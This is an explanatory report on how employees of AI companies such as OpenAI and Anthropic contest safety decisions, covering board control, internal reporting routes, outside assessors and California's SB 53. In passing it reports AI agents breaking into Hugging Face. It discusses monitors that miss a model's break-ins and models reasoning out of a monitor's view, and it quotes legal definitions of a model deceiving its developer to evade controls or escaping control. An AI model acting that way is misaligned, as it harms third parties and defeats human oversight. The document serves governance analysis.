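# How employees of AI companies contest safety decisions with boards controlled by outside owners

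## Who controls the boards of AI companies?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Their researchers and engineers sometimes think their employer is handling the risks badly, for example by releasing a model before testing it properly or by monitoring a system already in use too weakly. Some of them try to get the decision changed. A *safety decision* is any decision to train, test, release, monitor, secure or pause an AI system, or to change the rules that govern those steps.

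Employees of AI companies have contested safety decisions since at least 2014, when Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind, and were still doing so in late 2026. Most of these disputes are with managers and executives, but a few have reached the board of directors, which can make the final decision within the company on any matter it takes up. Directors are often chosen by an *outside owner*, meaning an investor, parent company, foundation or trust, other than the current staff, that can appoint, remove or overrule them. Predicting how an objection will fare therefore requires knowing who picks the board.

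### What a board does

Anthropic's *The Long Term Benefit Trust* describes an ordinary corporation as one where the board chooses and supervises the chief executive, whose team hires and manages everyone else. Directors meet a few times a year and decide by majority vote. Most have full-time jobs elsewhere, so they learn about the company mainly from its executives, which is a problem for an employee whose complaint is about those executives.

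Shareholders can normally elect and remove directors, with one vote per share. Founders who want to raise money from investors without giving up control create several classes of shares with different numbers of votes per share. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class. A company can also give one holder the right to fill particular board seats, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done.

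A board committee is a small group of directors who look after one subject for the rest, such as the accounts or executive pay. Some committees only advise, while others can take binding decisions. Anthropic has a safety and risk committee. Its members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*

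OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic are both *public benefit corporations*, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with American regulators before it sells shares to the public, lists three parts to this balance: the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the purpose itself, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. In practice this mostly gives directors discretion, including legal cover to hold back a profitable model for safety's sake. But directors have no formula for weighing the three parts. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with large enough holdings can sue over the balance, so employees can cite the purpose in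 an argument but can't enforce it simply as employees.

### Three levels of decision

Suppose a testing team finds a serious flaw in a model a week before its launch. The executives are the first people who can act on it. They can delay the launch, fix the flaw, or decide that the risk is acceptable and go ahead. Most disputes begin and end with the executives.

The board, or a committee to which it has delegated safety, oversees the executives. Directors can order a delay, rewrite the company's safety rules or, as a last resort, dismiss the chief executive, but only if they hear about the problem in time.

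An owner who can replace the board usually has no direct power over the product. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes this arrangement at Anthropic, where a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors. The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can replace directors but cannot dismiss the chief executive, which only the directors can do (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). To stop a launch against the board's wishes, the trustees would have to replace enough directors, and the new directors would then have to overrule the executives, which is unlikely to happen within a week. An owner therefore influences decisions mostly in advance, by choosing the directors and because the directors know they can lose their seats.

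### Who appoints the directors at each company

OpenAI has the simplest formal arrangement. Gioino (2026) reports in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints every director of the for-profit company, and that the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can veto safety-related decisions. Investors and staff elect no directors. But nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board, so an employee who appealed a board decision to the Foundation would be appealing to largely the same people. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor whom Gioino interviewed, argues that Sam Altman, the chief executive, selected the current board.

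OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public. It announced a confidential S-1 filing on 8 June 2026 without setting a date for the sale, according to Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion*. It then added two financial executives to its board, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of Bank of New York Mellon, who chairs the audit committee. The additions did not change who has the right to appoint directors, and the board still operates under the Foundation's oversight, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO* notes. Fried, a critic, suspects that the appointment rights could change next. He told Gioino that if the structure depressed the share price, he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the state attorneys general to modify their October 2025 agreement with it. OpenAI had not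 done so when he spoke. Mint also reports talks with the Trump administration about a government stake, but neither side has published the terms.

At Anthropic, the listing did change the rights to elect directors. Three groups used to elect the seven directors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. Holders of common stock elected two, the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, who are the company's chief executive and president. Investors with voting preferred stock elected one, Yasmin Razavi. The trust, whose trustees hold no shares for their own profit, had the right to elect the other four, but one of those seats was empty in early October 2026. That left three directors from the trust and three from elsewhere, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break ties. The trust therefore had no actual majority until somebody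 filled the seat.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) explains that the trust still elects four of the seven directors, one of whom needs additional approval, and that a general shareholder vote now fills the other three seats. Outside investors no longer have a reserved seat. The seven co-founders control the general vote through a company they own together, which holds a single Class F share. That share carries 50.1 percent of the vote however many new shares Anthropic sells, and holders of ordinary Class A stock split the remaining 49.9 percent.

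Voting power at Anthropic is far out of proportion to the money invested. By Lichtenberg's figures, the seven founders' own Class A stock was about a tenth of the company before the offering. By Zinner's, Amazon and Google together held 28 percent of the stock after it, but their Class N shares carry no general vote. Neither counts as an outside owner in the sense defined above. They and other suppliers may still have influence through contracts that govern when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Zinner adds that the existence of such rights does not show that any supplier has used them as pressure.

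Dario Amodei and the other founders decide by majority how to vote the Class F share. If they cannot form a majority, its votes generally follow the split among Class A holders. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a further 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes the share back without payment, according to Libnanews. The board then moves to staggered three-year terms, The Standard reports, so only about a third of the seats come up each year and a new owner cannot quickly replace the directors.

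Anthropic has also authorised Class E shares for employees other than the founders, with no claim on profits and a vote only on "certain limited matters". The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds that these votes are almost entirely proportional to the shares that employees have pledged to charity. He also concludes that the founders and employees, acting together, can overrule the trust. This power bears on how the company governs itself, but gives staff no say over whether a particular model is released. In ordinary director elections, employees vote only the Class A stock they own, which is part of the 49.9 percent of the vote that cannot win unless the founders fail to agree.

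The other three laboratories are part of larger companies. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, absorbed xAI before going public in 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI makes move to go public one week after rival Anthropic*. The listing concentrated power with Musk, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and has no independent board, although its founders once tried to get one. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of Alphabet's votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta in the same way.

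Arrangements like the Foundation and the trust remain rare. A *mission guardian* is a director, trustee or foundation with power over a company to protect its purpose rather than its profits. Fried counts only three companies that have ever given one the power to override investors, the third being the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Gioino notes that when Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati left OpenAI and founded their own AI companies, neither founder adopted a mission guardian. Start-ups usually give board seats to their founders and main investors instead. Before its listing, Anthropic had one seat for a main investor alongside the trust's four, and the table includes this earlier board to show what the listing replaced.

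| Company | Who appoints the directors | Who holds most votes | Do employees' shares carry votes? | Safety decisions reserved for the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation, all of them | The Foundation, on the choice of directors | Not on the choice of directors | Veto over safety-related decisions, through the Safety and Security Committee |
| Anthropic since its listing | The trust, four; the general vote, three | The seven founders, 50.1 percent of the general vote | Class A, yes; Class E, on limited matters only | Approval of changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published safety rules |
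| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, whose own shareholders elect its board | Page and Brin, at Alphabet | Mostly not: Google pays staff in non-voting Class C stock | None known |
| xAI | SpaceX, whose own shareholders elect its board | Musk, at SpaceX | Any votes are too few to outweigh Musk's | None known |
| Meta | Meta's shareholders | Zuckerberg | Yes, one vote a share, far too few to outweigh his | None known |
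| Anthropic as a start-up, to November 2026 | The trust, four; common stock, two; investors' preferred stock, one | No single holder; each class filled its own seats | Common stock, yes, for two seats | Approval of changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy |

"None known" means that the company has made no public commitment to reserve a particular safety decision for its directors, though they can still take up any matter. In September 2023, Anthropic committed in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that changes to the policy would need the board's approval, after the board consulted the trust.

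The three levels of decision are much less separate at some of these companies than at others. Meta's chief executive heads the first level and is also the shareholder who can replace the board, so an appeal to the highest level would return to the person who made the original decision. Musk is in the same position at SpaceX. Neither man is strictly an outside owner, because both work at the company, which makes their boards harder to turn against management. Meta's shareholders spent years trying to raise children's safety at annual meetings, and the company pushed back. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns on that subject, The Straits Times reports. The agreement did not result from a lost shareholder vote. Anthropic keeps the levels further apart because the trustees who elect most of its board do not run the company, but the founders' three seats belong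 to people who do.

### Voice, exit and unvested equity

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, is the standard account of what people do when an organisation they belong to goes wrong. One response is *voice*, the attempt to put things right from inside. At an AI company, this might be a question at a staff meeting, a memo to the head of research, a petition, or a letter to the directors. Hirschman thought voice was slow and uncertain, because its success depends on the complainers' bargaining power and on whether others join them.

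*Exit* means leaving, which requires neither anyone's agreement nor skill in persuasion. Hirschman argued that exit can both strengthen and weaken voice. Managers listen more to people who could plausibly leave, but those who care most about quality tend to leave first, and they would have been the most effective critics. When safety researchers resign over one decision, their company has fewer people left to object to the next.

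*Unvested equity* makes leaving an AI company expensive. These companies pay staff partly in shares or units that vest, or become the employee's own, in instalments, and anyone who leaves forfeits those that have not yet vested. For example, an engineer with 4,800 units that vest evenly each month over four years keeps 1,800 and forfeits 3,000 if she resigns after eighteen months. If the company has grown quickly, the forfeited units may be worth many years' salary, and she usually loses them if she is dismissed too. Vested shares are little immediate help when nobody can buy them, so private companies sometimes arrange sales. OpenAI was planning one in June 2026 at a price that valued the company at $852 billion, according to Mint. Such sales make it easier for long-serving staff to leave, but they don't cover unvested units.

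### Influence without a vote

Directors can quickly replace a chief executive, but they cannot replace a research staff. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026 and more than $6.6 million in yearly revenue per employee, according to figures thezvi takes from the S-1. The average is a crude guide, since some departures would have little effect and losing a few people who know how to train the next model could cost far more. But it gives an idea of how much revenue depends on employees whom rivals would gladly hire. Employees also know things that directors do not, so a board that wants to check what its executives say about a model's safety has to rely on the people who tested it, or on outsiders to whom those people explain their work.

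*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, builds a theory on this dependence. It calls staff and suppliers with large stakes in a start-up's future profits "superstakeholders". It argues that OpenAI and Anthropic designed their boards to resist shareholders but left them exposed to superstakeholders, who also wanted the company to make money and whom it could not do without. The main evidence is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which made the board give way without their needing a vote.

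If the theory is right, staff are less likely to slow down launches than some people hope, because being paid in equity gives them a reason to want the next launch too. Their threat to leave would be most believable when they make it to protect the value of their shares. Employees who demand that the company hold back a profitable model are asking colleagues to risk that value, so they would find it harder to get the whole company to sign.

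## How does an employee's safety objection reach the board?

Suppose an engineer is working on a model that her company plans to release in eight days. A second AI system, the monitor, will watch what the model does for its users and alert staff if the model starts breaking into other people's computers. The engineer stages some break-ins to test the monitor, and it misses a third of them. She thinks the release should wait until somebody fixes it. She cannot order a delay, so she has to persuade an executive to order one or get her objection to the directors.

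OpenAI and Anthropic have both published the rules that an engineer with a safety objection would have to follow. An engineer at Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI would find it harder to know where to take an objection, since none of those companies has publicly reserved a safety decision for its directors.

### From the engineer to the chief executive at OpenAI

An employee's objection goes first to her manager. OpenAI asks staff in its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) to raise safety problems in their ordinary discussions about research, products and launches, because judging these problems takes a lot of context. Managers must take a concern seriously and promptly pass it on. This is the fastest route, and if everyone agrees that there is a problem, such as a broken monitor, somebody will probably fix it at this stage.

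An employee's objection can run into trouble if the manager thinks the monitor is good enough. Better monitoring can take a lot of computing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent of computing. OpenAI asks staff who lose an argument to consider whether the decision came from good intentions, sound reasoning and proper debate. If it did, OpenAI says, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong."

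The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, looks at the release next. The group dates from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out its powers. The 2025 framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It applies only to harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A monitor that misses computer break-ins plausibly falls within the framework, but the group would normally have no reason to take up a case about one that misses bad medical advice.

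Before a launch that the framework covers, staff write a Safeguards Report, which explains how the model could cause severe harm, how well each protection works and how much risk remains. The group reads the report and can recommend the release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards too weak and recommend better ones. The engineer therefore wants her failed tests in the report. She can partly check whether they were included, because any employee may request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for very sensitive information.

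Her tests could still be left out. OpenAI lets teams reuse safeguards from earlier models, so a monitor that worked on the previous model may get little new testing. It is also less clear now who does the groundwork. The 2023 framework assigned a Preparedness team to report regularly to the group. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded this team in July 2026, but OpenAI insists that the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

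Even if the group agrees with the engineer, it cannot stop the release and can only make recommendations to "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or someone he designates. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, picks its chair, and decides whether to launch and how much risk to accept. It can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". At this step, only Sam Altman or his delegate can stop the release, and no published rule obliges either of them to answer the engineer.

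### Reporting to OpenAI's Compliance team

If Altman's delegate approves the launch, or if the engineer does not want to sign the objection, she can go to the Compliance team at any time. She can report openly or through the Integrity Line, an anonymous reporting service that OpenAI introduced in April 2024. Compliance can send her questions through the line without learning who she is, and OpenAI promises that it has no access to the technical data that would identify her. But if only three people tested the monitor, her colleagues may still guess who made the report.

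The next steps depend on how Compliance classifies the report. If the employee alleges that somebody broke an AI safety policy on purpose, Compliance treats the report as possible misconduct. It aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, assigns an investigator to collect documents and interview people, and normally updates the employee within 30 days. It may also tell the board's Audit Committee.

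If she reports only that the monitor is too weak, she has raised an "AI Safety Concern", which OpenAI handles through a process that it says is not a formal investigation. Compliance consults experts on the subject to find out whether "the right decision makers" are deciding with enough information. If it concludes that they are, it can close the matter. Otherwise, it can pass her concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee "as appropriate".

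Compliance would therefore check whether Altman's delegate knew about the missed break-ins, not whether it was right to release the model anyway. If the delegate knew, the objection can end there without any director hearing of it. The policy also sets no deadline for the review. Even the 30-day update OpenAI promises for misconduct would come about three weeks after the launch.

In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to "track and appropriately investigate" any reported breach of the framework. But under the newer policy, such breaches get the informal review unless they were intentional. An engineer who reports an unintentional breach may therefore get a weaker process than the framework seemed to offer.

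The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports people who report wrongdoing at AI companies, thinks the 2026 policy is better than the previous one. It had worried about conflicts of interest when OpenAI's lawyers were heavily involved in handling reports, and it welcomes Compliance's larger role and the separate category for safety. But it could not tell whether the experts Compliance consults come from inside or outside the company. This could decide the outcome of the engineer's objection, since the company's own experts on a monitor may well be the people who built it.

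### What the Safety and Security Committee can do

OpenAI created the committee in May 2024, weeks after its top executive on long-term AI risks resigned. The Irish Times reported that the first members were three directors and six employees, including Altman. An employee appealing against one of his decisions would therefore have been appealing partly to him. After a 90-day review, OpenAI turned the committee into an independent committee of the board under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

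OpenAI has described the committee's powers in several ways. In 2024, it announced that executives would brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases, and that the committee, "along with the full board", could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) said the committee could delay releases, but did not mention the full board. Two months later, the Preparedness Framework allowed the committee to review decisions and demand information, but gave the board the power to reverse decisions. Сизов (2026) writes in a Ukrainian news report, *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, that the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a model.

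The most natural way to reconcile these is that the chief executive decides and the committee can object, perhaps needing the rest of the board to make its objection binding. Such a veto is weaker than a requirement that the committee approve each launch, which would delay a launch until the members had looked into the monitor. With a veto, the launch goes ahead if they do nothing, and they may do nothing because nobody told them about the problem.

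The board could easily fail to hear of an employee's safety objection. At OpenAI, executives brief the board's safety committee, and Compliance chooses which employees' concerns to forward. The company has published no procedure for employees to put an item on the committee's agenda. An employee can also write or talk to a director. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher at OpenAI, discussed a proposal on keeping models' reasoning visible with a board member in the summer of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. But this requires knowing a director and giving up anonymity.

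An employee who took an objection to the committee would at least find one sympathetic member. Paul Christiano, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, joined it in September 2026. In announcing this, he warned that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level (Christiano, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, 2026). He has a vote on the OpenAI Foundation's board but is only a non-voting observer on the for-profit company's board (*Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI*, 2026).

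The committee is not known to have delayed any release. The most likely candidate for a delay was Astra, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI began releasing it in September 2026 with extra safeguards, but it is not known whether the committee asked for any of them.

The month before, OpenAI had paused two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release and held back its largest planned training run, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It did so after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. A vice president, Amelia Glaese, explained to reporters why staff could not proceed with their work (Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*), but there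 is no public evidence that the committee ordered the halt.

A committee with no recorded delays may still be useful, because executives may fix problems before a briefing if they expect Kolter to ask about them. But they may also bring him only the problems they have already fixed, and outsiders couldn't tell the difference.

Even less is known about the Mission Advisory Council. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired, addressed their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to the council, the committee and the Safety Advisory Group. They wrote that all three bodies were responsible for overseeing safety. But neither the Preparedness Framework nor the Raising Concerns Policy gives the council a role, so it is unclear what it may decide, and the engineer has no published way to reach it.

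These arrangements may soon change, because OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The committee will probably see the new version, because a companion document on how OpenAI meets its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, already requires staff to present any material update of its own text to the committee.

### The route at Anthropic

The same engineer could face a conflict of interest at Anthropic, with the same monitor and the same eight days. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated 8 July 2026, leaves the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. The officer is also one of the people who receive reports that the company has broken the policy, so the engineer could end up reporting a release to someone who approved it.

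Anthropic's policy lets staff send a complaint to someone other than the officer, and at least one recipient must be an executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a director. The policy does not require that director to be independent of management, though, and two executives, Dario and Daniela Amodei, sit on the board.

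An Anthropic employee can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting tool, according to AIWI. If she is unsure whether anyone has broken a rule, she can first make an informal inquiry, an option the company introduced in February (Anthropic, 2026). After she files a report, the company must investigate promptly, correct any problem it confirms, and keep a record. Anthropic's commitment is firmer than the one OpenAI makes for safety concerns.

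However, Anthropic makes this promise only for breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI points out that the company handles other misconduct under separate policies, which were not public when AIWI wrote. So the engineer has to show that a weak monitor breaches the policy, which is harder than showing that the monitor is weak.

An employee's best argument comes from the Risk Reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The company commits to either keeping its safeguards in line with what a report describes or tracking and reporting any noteworthy departures. If the last report described a monitor that caught nearly every break-in, and her team has quietly replaced it with a cheaper one, she can argue that the company broke this commitment. If the company promised little in the report, or has noted the change for its next one, she only disagrees with the company's judgement.

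An employee might have had a stronger case under the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed at the time to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The current commitments to delay are narrower, applying to models that could greatly speed up AI research, and only in certain competitive situations, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead or when its rivals already have strong protections. Anthropic says it may also pause in other circumstances, but an employee cannot point to a broken promise if it doesn't.

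Anthropic's directors are more certain to hear about the engineer's report than OpenAI's would be, though perhaps not in time. Anthropic updates its board every quarter on reports of possible breaches, including those it could not substantiate. It tells the directors promptly only if it has confirmed that a breach occurred and that the breach involves a material safety risk. If the investigators disagree with the engineer, the board may first read about her monitor two months after the launch.

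She can also reach the directors without accusing anyone of breaking a rule. When Anthropic drafts a Risk Report, it asks staff for criticism and later sends that feedback, with the report, to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. At least 200 employees see the full report, so several people could check its claims about the monitor. A clear two-page memo might be more effective here than a formal complaint.

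The directors and trustees usually get the memo after the chief executive and the officer have decided. But if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the danger already posed by its rivals' models, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report, so the memo should reach them before they decide. However, Anthropic does not write a new Risk Report for every model, and a launch in eight days may fall between two reports.

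| Who receives the objection | Can they stop the release? | What do they owe the engineer? | Can she stay anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: her manager | Only if the launch is theirs to delay | To take it seriously and pass it on | No |
| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | No, it recommends | A summary of its recommendation, if she asks | Only if Compliance forwards her report |
| OpenAI: chief executive or delegate | Yes | Nothing specified | Only if Compliance forwards her report |
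| OpenAI: Compliance | No | A review, and word when it has ended | Yes |
| OpenAI: Safety and Security Committee | It can delay one, perhaps only with the full board | Nothing specified | Only if Compliance forwards her report |
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes, by refusing approval | A prompt investigation by the company, if she alleges a breach | Yes |
| Anthropic: board | Yes | Nothing specified | Yes, if she uses the reporting tool |
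| Anthropic: Long-Term Benefit Trust | Not directly | Nothing specified | No separate channel is known |

It is hard to measure how well these reporting channels work, because neither OpenAI's policy nor the Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to publishing how many reports it receives or how many of them changed a release. AIWI's assessments are useful, but they cover what the companies have promised in writing, and a well-written policy can still fail if staff are too frightened to use it.

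### Taking the problem to an outside assessor

An *outside assessor* is an independent organisation that a company allows to examine its models or safeguards. It gives the engineer another possible route to the board, because directors may believe a respected outsider who has repeated her tests. Staff can also report to government agencies, a route that is governed by law and does not require the company's invitation.

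Anthropic's policy provides for outsiders to review its Risk Reports. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal ties to its staff, and the trust must approve them. They receive a nearly complete version of the report within a week of the board receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. A review is required only when the report covers the most capable models and the public version omits important information, but since April 2026 the trust can also request one at other times. A review would be much too slow to affect a launch in eight days, though it could affect the next one.

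Assessors who work inside the company could act sooner. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it would give staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, "employee-like access" to its offices, hardware, internal tools and systems, Hindustan Times reported. Anthropic told its employees to share information with METR, except for some categories it considered too likely to leak, including "model architectures", the designs that determine how a model processes information.

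That exception could matter a great deal for an objection about monitoring. Many monitors read the reasoning that a model writes down before it acts, and *monitorability* means how well people can follow what a model is doing in this way. A new architecture might let a model do more of its thinking without writing it down. If this is why the engineer's monitor fails, she could show METR the break-ins it missed but might not be allowed to explain why it missed them. METR might then recommend a better monitor when the real problem was the model's design.

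OpenAI ran a pilot in which researchers from two safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. METR said that OpenAI redacted some of the findings METR could share. OpenAI may have had good reasons, since it guards its designs closely, but readers cannot judge the redacted findings. Anthropic asks the reviewers of its Risk Reports to comment publicly on whether they agree with its redactions, so readers at least know when there is a dispute.

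The two sides had already disagreed about access during METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Glaese wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property, while Tomek Korbak, one of the researchers OpenAI later fired, worried that METR would not see enough. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry. In September, Altman publicly promised independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Korbak and colleagues urged the company in their letter to keep that promise.

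It is unclear whether staff at either company can bring a concern to an assessor in confidence. Anthropic has told its employees to share information with METR, but no promise that METR will not tell the company who said what appears in the reports of the agreement. AIWI's reading of Anthropic's reporting policy suggests a partial way round this. The reporting channel also seems to be open to research partners and evaluation organisations, so an assessor who had heard about the monitor could perhaps file a report without naming the engineer.

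At OpenAI the rules are less clear, and the risk to the engineer is greater. The company distinguishes between raising a concern and revealing a trade secret, but a detailed account of why a monitor fails could do both. OpenAI fired Korbak and his two colleagues after investigating their contacts with an outside researcher, though it says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information. Korbak told reporters that his former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties, and he wants OpenAI to write down how staff may deal with auditors.

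## What legal rights do employees have against the company?

An engineer in California who objects to a release starts from a weak legal position. California and nearly every other American state treat employment as *at will*, which means that either side can end it at any time, for no reason or for any reason the law doesn't forbid. Forbidden reasons include the employee's race and, in some circumstances, her having reported a breach of the law. Her employer could lawfully dismiss her for being wrong about a monitor, or because her manager was tired of the argument. To challenge a dismissal as *retaliation*, meaning punishment for raising a concern, she has to find a law that covers both what she reported and the person she told.

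She has probably signed a confidentiality agreement too, and it probably covers her test results. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. OpenAI's exit agreements even put departing employees' vested equity at risk, until press coverage made the company back down. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that ordinary whistleblower law was little help to the signatories because it protects people who report violations of the law, and the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

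California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees who report to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to fix the problem, if they have reasonable cause to believe that someone has broken a law or regulation. In 2024, a company could generally release a powerful model with a poor monitor without breaking any law or regulation.

### What SB 53 adds

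California's *SB 53* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026, gives employees more to report. Its first part places duties on "frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties fall on large developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all far above that revenue threshold.

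A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework, though the law excuses a statement made reasonably and in good faith.

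The duty to comply is the most useful of these for an objector, because a company that breaks a promise in its framework now breaks state law. An engineer who could previously say only that she disagreed may now have a violation to report. But she has to check which document contains the promise. OpenAI has a Frontier Governance Framework for its legal duties as well as the better-known Preparedness Framework, and the duty covers only promises in the framework that a company publishes to satisfy the law. A company can also rewrite that framework, as long as it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days.

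The second part of the law protects whistleblowers. According to the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), a "covered employee" is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

- somebody steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and harm results;
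- a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The engineer who tests the monitor is almost certainly covered. A product designer who happens to see the same results probably isn't, and the definition does not mention contractors. Employees outside the definition can still use section 1102.5 to report that the company has violated SB 53, but neither law protects them for reporting a danger that breaks no rule.

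A covered employee can be wrong, as long as she has reasonable cause to believe her information shows that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to do more than $1 billion of damage to property, and a fall in share prices does not count as damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

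To rely on the danger, our engineer would have to explain how a break-in that her monitor missed could plausibly become a billion-dollar attack, perhaps on a payments network or a group of hospitals. A general belief that the company is moving too fast would not be specific enough. The violation may be easier to show. If the company promised in its framework to have a monitor that catches such attacks, she only needs to compare that promise with her results.

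Every large developer must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. To use it, an employee needs only a good-faith belief in the danger or violation. The company must update her every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any officer or director accused in a report.

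This duty partly fills the gap in OpenAI's own procedure, which lets Compliance close a safety concern without telling any director. If a covered employee reports the monitor through the SB 53 channel, and the report meets the legal test, the directors must receive it within the quarter. However, the law does not specify how much detail they must receive, nor does it require them to answer.

### The same fact told to three people

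Suppose the engineer writes a two-page note saying that the monitor missed a third of the staged break-ins and that the company promised better in its framework. Whether the law protects her depends on who she gives the note to.

| Who receives the note | Does SB 53 protect her? | Would section 1102.5 protect a colleague whom SB 53 does not cover? | Does federal trade-secret immunity apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
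| Her manager | Yes | Yes, if the colleague reports a breach of law | Rarely needed, since the note stays inside the company |
| California's attorney general | Yes | Yes, if the colleague reports a breach of law | Yes, if she reports a suspected breach in confidence |
| A private safety evaluator, such as METR | No | No | No |

SB 53 covers disclosures to the engineer's manager, who is "a person with authority over the covered employee". It also covers disclosures to another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem, so she could safely take the note to the head of the safety team. A friend on another team does not qualify as a recipient. A company director probably does, as someone with authority over her, but the law does not mention directors as recipients, and no known court decision settles the question.

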